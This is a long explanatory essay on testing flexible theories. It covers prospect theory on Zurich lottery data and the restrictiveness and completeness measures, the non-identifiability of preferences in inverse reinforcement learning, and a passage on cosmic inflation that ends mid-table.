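In 2003, 179 people in Zurich stated the sure amount of money they would accept in place of each of 25 lotteries. Economists call this amount the lottery's certainty equivalent. One lottery paid 20 Swiss francs with a 95 per cent chance and otherwise nothing, so its average payout was 19 francs. Its average certainty equivalent was 15.16 francs, and individual answers ranged from 1 to 20. Adrian Bruhin and colleagues published the results in 2010, and most of the work below uses their data.

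### What a lottery is worth

The simplest rule, expected value, multiplies each prize by its chance and has no parameters. Expected utility theory adds one. It assumes that an amount z is worth z^α to a person, who averages these worths and converts the result back into money:

certainty equivalent = [p × a^α + (1 − p) × b^α]^(1/α)

Here a is the larger prize, b is the smaller prize, and p is the probability of winning a. If α is below 1, each extra franc matters less than the one before, and people value a lottery at less than its average payout.

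Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory (1992) also allows people to misjudge chances. In the version that economists have tested most on these data, a weight w(p) replaces p in the formula:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

If γ is below 1, people give small chances too much weight and large chances too little. Changing δ raises or lowers the whole curve. If γ and δ are both 1, the weight equals the chance, and the theory reduces to expected utility.

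A single lottery cannot separate the two theories. Expected utility gives 15.16 francs for the lottery above if α is 0.185. Prospect theory comes close if α is 1, γ is 0.5 and δ is 0.7, which are the best-fitting values that Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, found with α fixed at 1. The two give very different answers when the chance of winning changes:

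| Chance of winning 20 francs | Expected value | Expected utility, α = 0.185 | Prospect theory, α = 1, γ = 0.5, δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.77 |
| 50% | 10.00 | 0.47 | 8.24 |
| 95% | 19.00 | 15.16 | 15.06 |

Hardly anyone would sell a 50% chance of winning 20 francs for half a franc, so expected utility has to fit some lotteries less well in order to fit others. Prospect theory can fit a wider range of choices.

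A third theory, disappointment aversion, which Faruk Gul proposed in 1991, assumes that people especially dislike results worse than the sum they would have settled for. It has two parameters, α and η, and gives the better prize the weight p/(1 + (1 − p)η). A positive η lowers this weight for every p between 0 and 1, and a negative η raises it. So disappointment aversion cannot both overweight small chances and underweight large ones, as prospect theory does in the table.

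### Selten's area measure

Prospect theory fits lottery data very well, but with three parameters it might fit almost anything. Koopmans, who had formalized the idea of identification, and Olav Reiersøl proposed a yes-or-no test in 1950. They called a theory observationally restrictive if it excludes any of the results that would otherwise be possible. The economist Selten (1991), in *Properties of a measure of predictive success*, turned this into a number:

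predictive success = hit rate − area

The hit rate is the share of observations that the theory permits, and the area is the share of all possible outcomes that it permits. The theory's score is the hit rate minus the area. Suppose people answer five yes-or-no questions, which allows 32 patterns of answers, and a theory permits 8 of them. Its area is 0.25. If 60 per cent of people give one of the permitted patterns, the theory scores 0.35. A theory that permits all 32 patterns has a hit rate of 1 and an area of 1, so it scores zero even though it fits every observation.

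The measure works well for theories that permit some outcomes and rule out others. *A Further Investigation of Selten's Measure of Predictive Success* used it to rank theories of choice under risk, with questions chosen so that the theories would make different predictions.

The area measure fails for formulas with adjustable numbers. A set of 25 certainty equivalents is a point in a 25-dimensional space, and the points that prospect theory can match exactly form a three-dimensional surface within it. Einsiedler (2026) explains in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* that such a surface has no volume, so every such formula has an area of zero. Each would count as maximally restrictive, even if its surface passes so close to every point that no realistic data could rule it out. The one-parameter formula that stores data in the digits of its parameter is an extreme case, because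 its area is zero but it comes within 0.01 of all possible measurements.

Selten's measure also doesn't depend on where the permitted outcomes lie. Suppose an experiment measures two quantities, each between 0 and 1. One theory requires the second to be larger than the first. Another divides the square of possible results into small cells, like a chessboard, and permits only the black ones. Both permit half the square, but the chessboard theory rules out almost nothing in practice, since every forbidden result is very close to a permitted one.

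### Fitting theories to invented data

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang replaced exact matches with distances. Their measure, restrictiveness, is based on how closely a theory can fit computer-generated data. In the square, the theory that requires a larger second outcome scores about 0.30, and the chessboard scores about 0.02.

For the lotteries, the computer draws a random certainty equivalent for each of the 25, somewhere between the two prizes. It discards the whole set if a lottery with better prizes and a better chance is ever worth less than an inferior one, a condition that economists call respect for dominance. It then finds the parameter values that bring the theory as close as possible to the invented answers, and records the average squared error that remains. It does the same for a naive rule, here expected value, and repeats the process many times:

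restrictiveness = average error of the theory / average error of the naive rule

A score of 0 means the theory can match any sensible data, and a score of 1 means it does no better than the naive rule.

A companion measure, completeness, compares the theory's error on real held-out answers with the errors of the naive rule and of the best possible rule. The best possible rule predicts the average answer that other people gave to the same lottery, so its error comes from disagreement between people. In the Zurich data, the average squared errors were 98.3 for the naive rule (expected value), 63.8 for prospect theory and 61.9 for the best possible rule. Prospect theory therefore achieved (98.3 − 63.8)/(98.3 − 61.9), or 95 per cent, of the possible improvement.

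Its restrictiveness was only 0.29. On average it removed 71 per cent of the naive rule's error on invented answers, so a good fit to real answers was likely whatever people had said. Fudenberg and colleagues concluded in 2020 that prospect theory captures some structure beyond respect for dominance, but not very much. They also tried versions with fewer free parameters:

| Free parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
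|---|---|---|
| α, γ and δ | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| α and γ | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| γ and δ | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| α only (expected utility) | 0.18 | 0.81 |

Fixing α at 1 lowers completeness by only 0.04 and raises restrictiveness by 0.20. With α as the only free parameter, the theory rules out a lot but predicts only slightly better than expected value does.

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang published a version under the same title in January 2026 with a revised calculation. It used 1,000 invented data sets instead of 100, limited α and γ to at most 1, and divided one average error by the other instead of averaging the ratios. It also converted worth back into money, a step missing from the preprint's formula. The main result hardly changed, with a completeness of 0.95 and a restrictiveness of 0.28. Disappointment aversion had a completeness of 0.27 and a restrictiveness of 0.47.

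The conclusions about individual parameters changed between the preprint and the published version. The preprint's table suggests that α adds flexibility for little gain. The published version instead finds that δ, the height of the weighting curve, lowers restrictiveness a lot and barely improves completeness. Both versions support including γ, which sets how strongly the curve bends. Conclusions about which parameters are worth including are therefore less secure than the finding that the whole formula is flexible.

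### A theory that fits worse but risks more

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang also tested models of how people play a game for the first time. The data covered 466 games in which each player chooses among three actions and a table shows the payoffs. In the Poisson cognitive hierarchy model, some players choose at random, others choose the best reply to random players, and more sophisticated players reply to a mixture of the simpler types. The model's only parameter sets the average number of steps of reasoning.

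The game model removed 44 per cent of the naive rule's error on real play, a completeness of 0.44, but only about 1 per cent on invented play, a restrictiveness of 0.99 in the published version (the preprint gave 0.92). The corresponding figures for prospect theory are 95 and 72 per cent. By Roberts and Pashler's standard, the game model's fit is more impressive, though poorer, because the model would have failed on nearly any other data. A rival model, also with one parameter, assumes that everyone replies to random play but makes mistakes. Its completeness was 0.73 and its restrictiveness 0.97.

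A theory's restrictiveness depends on the lotteries used to test it as well as on its formula. Fudenberg and colleagues found that prospect theory's restrictiveness was 0.57 on lotteries with three possible prizes and 0.83 on lotteries with six. An experimenter can therefore test prospect theory more stringently by using lotteries with more prizes. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, points out that a good fit to such data would be stronger evidence for the theory.

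### Taking the parameters from earlier studies

Both measures score a family of models by its best-fitting member. Completeness uses held-out data, but the parameter values are still estimated from other people in the same experiment. Economists who use prospect theory usually have expectations about which parameter values will fit. For instance, they expect γ to be well below 1 because many experiments have found this.

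Einsiedler treats these expectations as part of the theory. She gives each parameter a prior taken from published estimates, draws 1,000 sets of values from the priors, scores each set on the Zurich lotteries without adjusting anything, and averages the scores. For prospect theory, the priors draw on a meta-analysis of 812 estimates from 166 papers and centre on about 0.7 for α, 0.73 for γ and 1.05 for δ. With these central values, the predicted value of the lottery with a 95 per cent chance of 20 francs is 17.2 francs, which is closer to the observed 15.16 than the expected value of 19 is.

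The naive rule this time is to predict the midpoint between the two prizes, which was 10 francs for that lottery. Its average squared error over all the lotteries was 133.7, compared with 61.7 for the best possible rule.

| Theory | Error when fitted | Error with earlier studies' values | Completeness when fitted | Completeness with earlier studies' values | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
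| Prospect theory | 63.7 | 87.6 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 66% |
| Expected utility | 89.3 | 96.2 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 85% |
| Disappointment aversion | 88.6 | 132.3 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 3% |

A third of prospect theory's success therefore came from fitting it to the Zurich answers, and the other two thirds was available beforehand. Disappointment aversion fits slightly better than expected utility, but nearly all of its success came from fitting. Predictions from its published estimates would have been no better than guessing the midpoint.

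The formulas alone were useless for forecasting. When Einsiedler drew parameter values evenly from the permitted ranges, all three theories predicted less accurately than the midpoint, and prospect theory's completeness was −0.50. Most of what researchers knew in advance was in the parameter values.

This method penalizes a vague prior more heavily than the Occam factor does. The marginal likelihood depends mainly on the parameter values that fit well, because badly fitting ones add almost nothing to the average. Einsiedler averages the errors, so every badly fitting value counts in full.

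### How the trade-off disappeared

When Einsiedler scored only the formulas, prospect theory fit best and was the least restrictive, with a restrictiveness of 0.14, compared with 0.28 for disappointment aversion and 0.34 for expected utility. These figures are on a different scale from those of Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, because Einsiedler divides by the error of the worst possible rule and does not require invented answers to respect dominance.

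She then adds a second score for how narrowly the prior concentrates on part of what the formula can predict, and combines the two:

total restrictiveness = 1 − (1 − formula score) × (1 − prior score)

For prospect theory this is 1 − (1 − 0.140) × (1 − 0.949), or 0.956. Disappointment aversion also gets 0.956, and expected utility gets 0.877. Prospect theory is now the best predictor and ties for most restrictive, so there is no longer a trade-off between flexibility and fit.

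Part of this reversal comes from how the score works. If earlier studies narrow each parameter to about a third of its range, a theory with one parameter keeps about a third of its possible predictions, and a theory with three keeps about a twenty-seventh. A theory with more parameters can therefore get more credit when those parameters are narrowed. Einsiedler calculates that expected utility would overtake prospect theory only if the formula's score counted more than five times as much as the prior's.

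A narrow prior also gives a theory a high restrictiveness score whether or not the prior is right, as disappointment aversion shows. Restrictiveness is therefore informative only alongside completeness, which falls when a narrow prior favors the wrong parameter values.

The shares in the table also depend on the naive rule. If expected value replaces the midpoint, Einsiedler's error figures imply that prospect theory keeps 31 per cent of its fitted completeness and expected utility only 23 per cent. Expected utility's 85 per cent looked good mainly because multiplying prizes by their chances already beats the midpoint easily. With parameters from earlier studies, expected utility's error was 96.2, against 98.2 for expected value, which needs no earlier studies. Prospect theory with parameters from earlier studies still beats expected value, but by less than it beats the midpoint.

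### Who decides which invented data are sensible

A theory's restrictiveness depends on which data the computer is programmed to generate. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang compare choosing these data to choosing the alternatives when calculating the power of a statistical test, and say that intuition and prior knowledge have to guide the choice. Roberts and Pashler's method has the same difficulty.

Prospect theory's restrictiveness stayed between 0.27 and 0.32 when Fudenberg and colleagues slightly altered the random distribution 100 times. Dropping the requirement of dominance raised it only from 0.28 to 0.29. Without that requirement, the errors of both prospect theory and expected value grew, so restrictiveness, which is the ratio of the two, barely changed.

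Dominance may still matter even though the ratio is stable, and the two papers seem to differ on how much. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang describe it as a large part of what prospect theory rules out for lotteries with two prizes. In Einsiedler's figures, the average squared distance from random answers to the nearest answers that respect dominance is about a third of the average squared distance to the nearest answers that prospect theory can produce. By that measure, most of what prospect theory rules out is not ruled out by dominance alone.

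Neither set of invented data looks much like people's real answers. None of Einsiedler's 1,000 random sets respected dominance, and because the computer drew each answer separately, two nearly identical lotteries could get very different values. Answers that change smoothly from one lottery to the next would be more realistic, and probably easier for a smooth formula to fit. Measuring a theory against these invented data may therefore make it look more restrictive than measuring it against realistic data would.

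### Whether earlier studies make a fair prior

Einsiedler's estimates from other experiments are not a wholly independent constraint, because one of the 166 papers in the meta-analysis reported the Zurich data. She notes this and considers that paper's weight small. She also had to choose how wide to make each prior, based on how much estimates varied between studies. She had only three studies for disappointment aversion, so its poor result may reflect the small number of studies as well as a weak theory.

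The Zurich results had also been public for 16 years. A stricter test would fix the priors before anyone collected the answers.

Einsiedler also tested priors on the same people's valuations of 25 lotteries in which they could only lose money. She took these priors from published estimates for losses. Prospect theory had a completeness of 0.98 on these lotteries when fitted to the valuations, but −0.29 with the published values, which is worse than the midpoint. The other two theories did worse still. Across gains and losses together, expected value beat all three.

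The main cause was α, which had to be about 1.4 to match the answers. The prior gave values that high a probability of about 2 per cent. Two lotteries with very large stakes pushed the estimate up, because people were more cautious about large losses than the formula allows. The near-perfect fit had hidden the mismatch with the prior, because α was fitted to those same answers.

Einsiedler also tried a prior based on people who had answered similar questions elsewhere. Bruhin and colleagues had sorted participants in Zurich in 2006 and Beijing in 2005 into two types, about a fifth who treated probabilities almost accurately and four fifths who distorted them. Einsiedler used this mixture to predict the spread of answers to each lottery. On a version of completeness that scores the whole spread, prospect theory reached 0.70 with this prior, compared with 0.89 when fitted. On losses it reached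 0.63, so this prior carried over much better than the one for an average person.

But drawing parameter values evenly from the permitted ranges also gave 0.70 for gains, so knowing the types in other samples was no better than assuming that people vary across the whole range. The Beijing types alone scored 0.10 and the Zurich types 0.57, but together they did well because each covered answers the other missed.

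### Whether restrictiveness is a virtue

A theory that rules out a great deal may also rule out the truth, in which case its restrictiveness is worthless. Fudenberg and colleagues tested a detailed model of how news of a loan scheme spreads through social networks in 43 Indian villages. Its restrictiveness was 0.93, but its completeness was only 0.07. A linear model based on how well connected the village leaders were did better on both measures, with a restrictiveness of 0.98 and a completeness of 0.26.

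They prefer the more restrictive of two theories that predict equally well, because a flexible theory may fit details of one data set that do not hold elsewhere. Liang reports evidence for this from work by Andrews and colleagues on choices under risk. Machine-learning algorithms predicted better than economic models when the training and test data came from the same setting, but worse when they came from different ones. The economic models predicted better specifically when the new lotteries differed from the old ones.

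Liang also explains why restrictiveness and completeness conflict. If we knew the true rule, a theory consisting of that rule alone would be perfectly complete and as restrictive as possible. We accept more flexible theories because we are unsure of the rule, or because it differs from one population to another. If people in Zurich and Beijing have different values of γ, for example, a correct theory must let γ vary.

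The same is true within a single population. When Einsiedler treats a theory as a description of how people vary, she can calculate how restrictive the population itself is, which is how far its answers are from being spread evenly between the prizes. For the Zurich lotteries this was 0.185, on a scale where 1 means that everyone gives the most extreme answer. If a theory's restrictiveness is r and the population's is r*, then

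completeness ≤ 1 − (√(r/r*) − 1)²

A theory can reach full completeness only if its r equals r*, the population's own value. Expected utility with one value of α for everyone has an r of 0.571, so its completeness cannot exceed 0.43, and it scored −0.15. Prospect theory with a fitted mixture of people has an r of 0.166, close to r*, and scored 0.89. On this reading, a theory should rule out about as much as the population does, and ruling out more counts against it.

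## Inferring what someone wants from what they do

Models of choice under risk assume that people who put a price on a lottery want money. In most of life nobody can take the goal for granted, so it becomes a free input. Popper objected that this let Alfred Adler's theory explain opposite acts. Feelings of inferiority could explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one, as long as the interpreter decided afterwards what each man needed to prove. Popper thought Freud's theory could also explain both, by attributing the drowning to repression and the rescue to sublimation, the redirection of an impulse towards something admirable. In 1919 he told Adler about a child's case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler explained it easily, though he had never seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper suspected that Adler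 would now count this case as further confirmation.

Psychoanalysts share this problem with everyone who explains actions. An explanation combines a goal with some way of pursuing it, but the person explaining sees only the action. For example, a woman says she is on a diet but buys cake whenever she passes the bakery. Her friends think she wants to lose weight and gives in to temptation. A stranger might think she just wants cake.

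### One behaviour, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put the problem in one equation:

p(R) = π

The reward function R gives a number for how much the person wants each action in each situation. The planner p turns those wants into actions, including every bias and mistake. The policy π lists what the person does in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further watching adds nothing. The observer still has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function. Any reward function fits, because there is always a planner that ignores the rewards and produces the same policy.

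The dieter buys cake at the bakery, eats it at home, and weighs herself the next morning. These are five ways to split her policy:

| Reading | What she wants | How she turns wants into actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | To be slimmer, though she enjoys cake | Plans well until there is cake in front of her |
| Tailored goal | 1 point for each thing she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Always takes the action with the most points |
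| Perfect anti-pursuer | −1 point for each thing she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Always takes the action with the fewest points |
| No goal | Nothing: every action scores 0 | Follows a fixed rule: buy, eat, weigh |
| Sensible, reversed | To be heavier, though she dislikes cake | Does what a person with the opposite wants and a weakness for cake would do |

All five predict the same behaviour, even in situations that nobody has observed. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about this result, compares such "prediction-identical" preferences to two versions of general relativity that no data could distinguish. A physicist can use either version, but a friend who wants to help the dieter has to know whether to hide the cake or bring her more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the friend does, some reward function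 makes the resulting loss at least half the worst possible loss. Every reward function is compatible with what the dieter does, so the friend can't rule that one out by watching her.

### Why simplicity does not select the sensible reading

Most people would reject the tailored goal as contrived and look for the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description.

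Given any split of the policy, a computer can work out the behaviour with one more short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. So no split can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. A few extra lines turn that program into the tailored goal, which gives 1 point to whatever action the program outputs and 0 to the rest, paired with a planner that takes the action with the most points. The anti-pursuer and the agent with no goal are just as easy to build. If the shortest program for the behaviour takes 10,000 binary digits and each conversion takes 100, every split needs at least 9,900 digits, and each of these three odd readings needs at most 10,100.

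The sensible reading cannot be much shorter than its rivals, and it may be far longer, because it has to specify which of the dieter's actions are mistakes and how serious they are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account of these people would have to state how much the digits distorted each price, and why the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. Observers also disagree about such matters. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people change their minds about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about lotteries. If the sensible reading takes 12,000 digits, and each extra digit halves a reading's prior weight, it starts out 2¹⁹⁰⁰ times less probable than the tailored goal.

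Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible reading is longer than the odd ones. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might already contain something like goals and a planner, because brains may produce behaviour that way. The sensible reading would then be about as short as the odd ones, but a preference for simplicity would still barely favour any of them. The reversed reading would also be about as short, since it only adds a minus sign to both the planner and the reward function.

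The measure also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a single character stands for the sensible reading, but they would first have to know which reading was sensible. Counting running time as well as length does not remove the problem, because a program for the agent with no goal runs about as fast as one that just produces the behaviour.

People nevertheless judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they could not have learned from observation alone.

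### What a stable preference forbids

Economists face the same problem when they say that people maximise utility, a number for how much a person values each option. Suppose the dieter chooses fruit when a café offers fruit and cake, but cake when it offers fruit, cake and ice cream. If each dessert has a fixed utility and no two are equal, she cannot be maximising it. But if utility may depend on the menu, an economist can assign 1 to whatever she chose from each menu and 0 to everything else. As with the tailored goal, the claim that she maximises utility then rules out nothing she could choose. Menus can matter for good reasons. In Amartya Sen's example, a polite guest takes an apple from a bowl of two but won't take the last one. If politeness is the reason, it should also affect whether the guest takes the last biscuit, which can be checked.

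A preference that stays the same does exclude some patterns, as the dieter's purchases in two weeks show:

| Week | Price of a salad | Price of a cake | What she buys | What she spends | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 salads, 4 cakes | £10 | £8 |
| 2 | £2 | £1 | 4 salads, 2 cakes | £10 | £8 |

In week 1 she could have bought the second week's basket and had £2 left for more food. If she prefers more food to less, she must like the first basket better. In week 2 she could have bought the first week's basket with £2 to spare, so she must like the second one better, which is impossible if her preferences stayed the same.

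Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a stable preference rules out only such cycles, over two or more purchases. If a finite record of prices and purchases contains none, the purchases maximise some utility function in which more is better. Without the condition that more is better, any record would fit, because a shopper who does not care what she gets could buy anything, like the dieter with no goal.

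Some budgets make the test more demanding than others. If the dieter could afford everything in week 2 that she could afford in week 1, and more, no pair of purchases would form a cycle. Economists who measure restrictiveness find that their results also depend on which lotteries they use. A defender could also say that the dieter's tastes had changed between the two weeks, but if tastes may change every week, no record of purchases can contradict the theory.

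### Priors supplied after the fact

Some psychologists explain perception and thought by assuming that the mind combines evidence with a prior, as Bayes' theorem prescribes, and then chooses a response by how good or bad its outcomes would be. The modeller has to supply the prior, the probability of the evidence under each possibility, and the value of each outcome. When people lift two objects of equal weight, the smaller one feels heavier. A prior that larger things weigh more predicts the opposite, so some researchers called this illusion anti-Bayesian. In 2016 Megan Peters, Wei Ji Ma and Ladan Shams explained it with a Bayesian model in which people also infer how dense the objects are. That assumption alone could have been added just to fit the illusion, but the model also made a new prediction, which their experiment confirmed.

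Matt Jones, later a co-author of the proof about reaction-time models, and Bradley Love objected in 2011 that many Bayesian modellers showed that behaviour was optimal under assumptions they had chosen themselves, without measuring people's surroundings or studying the mental processes involved. Nick Chater and colleagues replied in "The imaginary fundamentalists" that nobody held the position Jones and Love were attacking, and that Bayesian researchers already paid attention to both surroundings and mental processes.

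Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis took this criticism further in "Bayesian just-so stories in psychology and neuroscience" (2012). They argued that modellers could alter priors, probabilities and utilities in so many arbitrary ways that the models became unfalsifiable, and that the models rarely predicted data better than simpler non-Bayesian ones. Thomas Griffiths, Chater, Dennis Norris and Alexandre Pouget replied that the critics had misunderstood the aim. They said researchers seldom claim that people are nearly optimal, and use the models to ask why people behave as they do, given the problems they face. Bowers and Davis responded that many published papers do claim optimality.

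Evidence from outside the task answers the objection that a modeller can choose a prior to fit the data, which applies even if the modeller gives up the claim of optimality. For example, people judge the shape of a shaded surface as if light came from above. In 2004 Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst let volunteers touch the surfaces they were looking at, and used this feedback to shift the light direction the volunteers assumed. The shift carried over to a different visual task, which suggests that people do hold such an assumption.

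### Assuming how people make mistakes

Researchers who infer goals from behaviour usually assume a planner and then look for the reward function. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning, and economists call it dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields have arrived at much the same formula:

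chance of choosing an action = e^(value of the action/σ) / sum of the same expression over all actions

The value of an action includes its expected later consequences. σ is the amount of noise. If σ is 1, a person chooses a salad over a cake 73 per cent of the time when the salad is worth one point more, and 95 per cent when it is worth three points more.

A perfect planner would choose the salad every time, whether it was worth one point more or a hundred. So a person who makes mistakes in this pattern reveals more about what they want than one who makes none. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions remain possible given unlimited data of each kind. A perfect planner's choices fit any reward function with the same best actions, while the choices of a planner who makes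 these mistakes fit a much smaller set. People's comparisons of two courses of events also reveal more if they contain mistakes of this kind than if they are always right.

When people are still learning what they like, what we can infer about their preferences also depends on how we assume they learn. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that if we assume just that a learner's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero, we can recover only the learner's best action. If we assume instead that the learner chooses by the noise formula, using estimates of each action's value that approach the truth fast enough, we can recover how much the learner values each action, up to a constant.

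The extra information comes from the assumed pattern of mistakes. If the dieter buys cake on 73 per cent of her visits to the bakery, the formula implies that she values cake one point more than the alternative. The formula cannot represent someone who would rather not buy the cake but gives in most days. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely choose perfectly or make mistakes in exactly this pattern.

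*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead learns how goals lead to behaviour from cases where the goal is already known. These cases constrain the planner independently, but the method assumes that people whose goals are unknown make mistakes in the same way as the people in those cases.

### Watching the same person in different environments

Even a correct planner leaves part of the goal unidentified if the observer sees only one environment. Suppose the dieter's salad is worth 9 points to her and her cake 8. One possibility is that she enjoys the salad itself. Another is that she gets nothing from the salad but enjoys being lighter the next day, which is worth 10 points, and that a day's delay takes off a tenth. Her choices are the same in both cases, but they diverge if her circumstances change:

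| Circumstances | Chance of salad if she likes the salad itself | Chance of salad if she likes being lighter the next day |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 73% | 73% |
| The salad has so much dressing that she is no lighter | 73% | 0.03% |
| She values tomorrow half as much as today | 73% | 5% |

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that this ambiguity is general. Under the noise formula, the reward functions that produce a given policy are exactly those of the form

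f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v in the next situation)

where f(s, a) is the reward for action a in situation s, π(a|s) is the observed chance of that action, λ is the amount of noise, and γ is the value of a reward tomorrow relative to today. The function v is the value of being in each situation, and any v will do. With two situations and two actions there are four unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only two numbers, one chance for each situation.

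Cao and colleagues then show that two environments can remove the ambiguity if the actions have sufficiently different consequences in each, or if the person discounts the future at sufficiently different rates. The choices then determine the rewards, except that the same constant can be added to all of them without affecting any choice. The proof assumes that the rewards are the same in both environments and that the observer knows the policies, the noise, the discount rates and the probability of each consequence. With two situations and two actions, two environments give four numbers to determine three unknown differences between rewards. The choices can therefore contradict the assumptions, in which case no reward function fits both environments.

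A reward function learned in one environment may fail in another. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards depend on an action's consequences and those consequences change, data from the old environment may leave the new rewards unconstrained wherever the consequences differ. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the choice of environment also matters. It compares two small grids with the same features in different layouts. Data from one grid yield a reward function that works in both, but data from the other are ambiguous, so a reward function learned from them can fail in the first.

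Armstrong and Mindermann say that no number of environments will resolve their version of the problem. This is consistent with Cao and colleagues' theorem, which assumes the planner is known. If the planner is unknown, the tailored goal rewards whatever the person does in each new environment.

### Beliefs, inner workings and new tasks

People's actions also depend on their beliefs. A woman takes an umbrella if she thinks the chance of rain times the harm of getting wet exceeds the nuisance of carrying it. She might think the chance is 50 per cent and the harm three times the nuisance, or that the chance is 10 per cent and the harm fifteen times the nuisance. The product is the same, so we can't tell which she thinks from seeing her take the umbrella, but asking her about the forecast would help. We can also infer beliefs from actions when we know the person's goal. Rawat and Rust cite a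 case in which researchers could infer tennis players' beliefs about serving because they knew the players wanted to win.

When nobody can measure someone's beliefs separately, it may be possible to narrow down what they will do, though not always. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine an AI system that chooses between two treatments. It has correctly learned that the first works for 60 per cent of patients and the second for 40 per cent. A doctor then wants to use the system for patients who also take a drug that controls their blood pressure. In one model of the disease that matches all the observations, the first treatment would work for 80 per cent of these patients and the second for 20 per cent. In another, the first would work for 40 per cent and the second for 80 per cent. The system might have learned either model, so nobody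 can predict which treatment it will choose.

The data narrow the range, as in Manski's examples. The first treatment's advantage lies between −40 and +80 percentage points, whereas without data it could lie anywhere from −100 to +100. In other cases the limits are tight enough to rule out a decision, especially if the new circumstances were common in the old data. Bellot and colleagues assume that the system makes the best choice according to its own model, and that this model is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where they observed it.

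How someone reaches a decision is also evidence of what they want. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a very strong hand. She may want his money, or she may have judged from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers, and want to flatter him by letting him win. If we could see that her decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's manner, we would conclude that she wanted the money. This works only if we know which parts of her thinking represent the cards. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises the same difficulty for researchers who look for goals inside AI models. Measures based on behaviour depend on assumptions about goals and agents, and measures based on a model's internal states depend on what those states mean.

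The most direct test is to infer a goal from one task and use it, unchanged, to predict behaviour in another. Rawat and Rust describe how Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues used the choices Danish car owners made under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars to estimate what those owners want, then calculated what they would do if that tax fell and petrol tax rose. Nobody can check such a forecast until a government makes the change.

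Daniel McFadden and colleagues were able to check the preferences they inferred from people's choices. In the early 1970s they used trips by car and bus to estimate how commuters around San Francisco weighed time against cost, and predicted that 6.3 per cent would travel to work on the new BART railway. The official forecast was 15 per cent, and the actual share was 6.2 per cent. McFadden later said they had been lucky to come so close. But they had estimated the preferences before anyone in the survey could take the train, so they could not have adjusted their estimates to fit the result.

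## Cosmic inflation: a dispute over whether a flexible theory can be tested

McFadden made his forecast before the railway opened and could check it afterward. Cosmologists studying the first moments of the universe have only one universe to observe, and the free input in inflation, their leading theory of that period, is a whole curve rather than a few numbers.

Cosmic inflation, which the physicist Alan Guth proposed around 1980, holds that the universe expanded enormously in a tiny fraction of a second, shortly after the big bang. The expansion would have flattened and smoothed space, which would explain why the cosmic microwave background (CMB), the oldest light in the universe, has almost the same temperature in every direction. It would also have stretched random quantum fluctuations to astronomical size. Astronomers see these as hot and cold spots in the CMB, which differ from the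 average by about 0.01 per cent. Gravity later gathered the denser regions into galaxies.

Physicists attribute the expansion to a hypothetical field, the inflaton. The curve relating the field's energy to its strength is called its potential. The field moves slowly down this curve, like a ball on a gentle slope, and space expands rapidly until the field nears the bottom. The field's energy then turns into matter and radiation, a stage called reheating. Nobody has detected the inflaton, and the theory does not specify its potential, so theorists have proposed hundreds of possible potentials.

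### From a curve to two numbers

Two measurable quantities best distinguish the proposals. The spectral tilt, n_s, describes how the power of density ripples depends on their width. If it is exactly 1, ripples of all widths have equal power, and if it is 0.965, ripples ten times as wide have about 8 per cent more power. The tensor-to-scalar ratio, r, compares the power in gravitational waves from inflation with the power in the density ripples. Nobody has yet found the distinctive pattern these waves would leave in the polarization of the CMB.

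Both follow from the shape of the potential V at the point where the field was when the visible ripples formed:

ε = ½(V′/V)² and η = V″/V

n_s = 1 − 6ε + 2η and r = 16ε

V′ is the slope of the curve, V″ is the rate at which the slope changes, and φ is the field's strength in units set by the strength of gravity. One of the simplest potentials is V = ½m²φ². Its slope is m²φ and V″ is m², so ε and η both equal 2/φ² and do not depend on m.

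The value of φ depends on how much expansion was still to come. If the universe had yet to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) N times over, φ² was about 4N. Theorists usually take N to be 50 to 60. With N at 60, φ² is 240, so n_s is 1 − 8/240, or 0.967, and r is 32/240, or 0.13. The same method gives these approximate results for other curves:

| Potential | Tilt, N = 50 | Tilt, N = 60 | r, N = 50 | r, N = 60 |
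|---|---|---|---|---|
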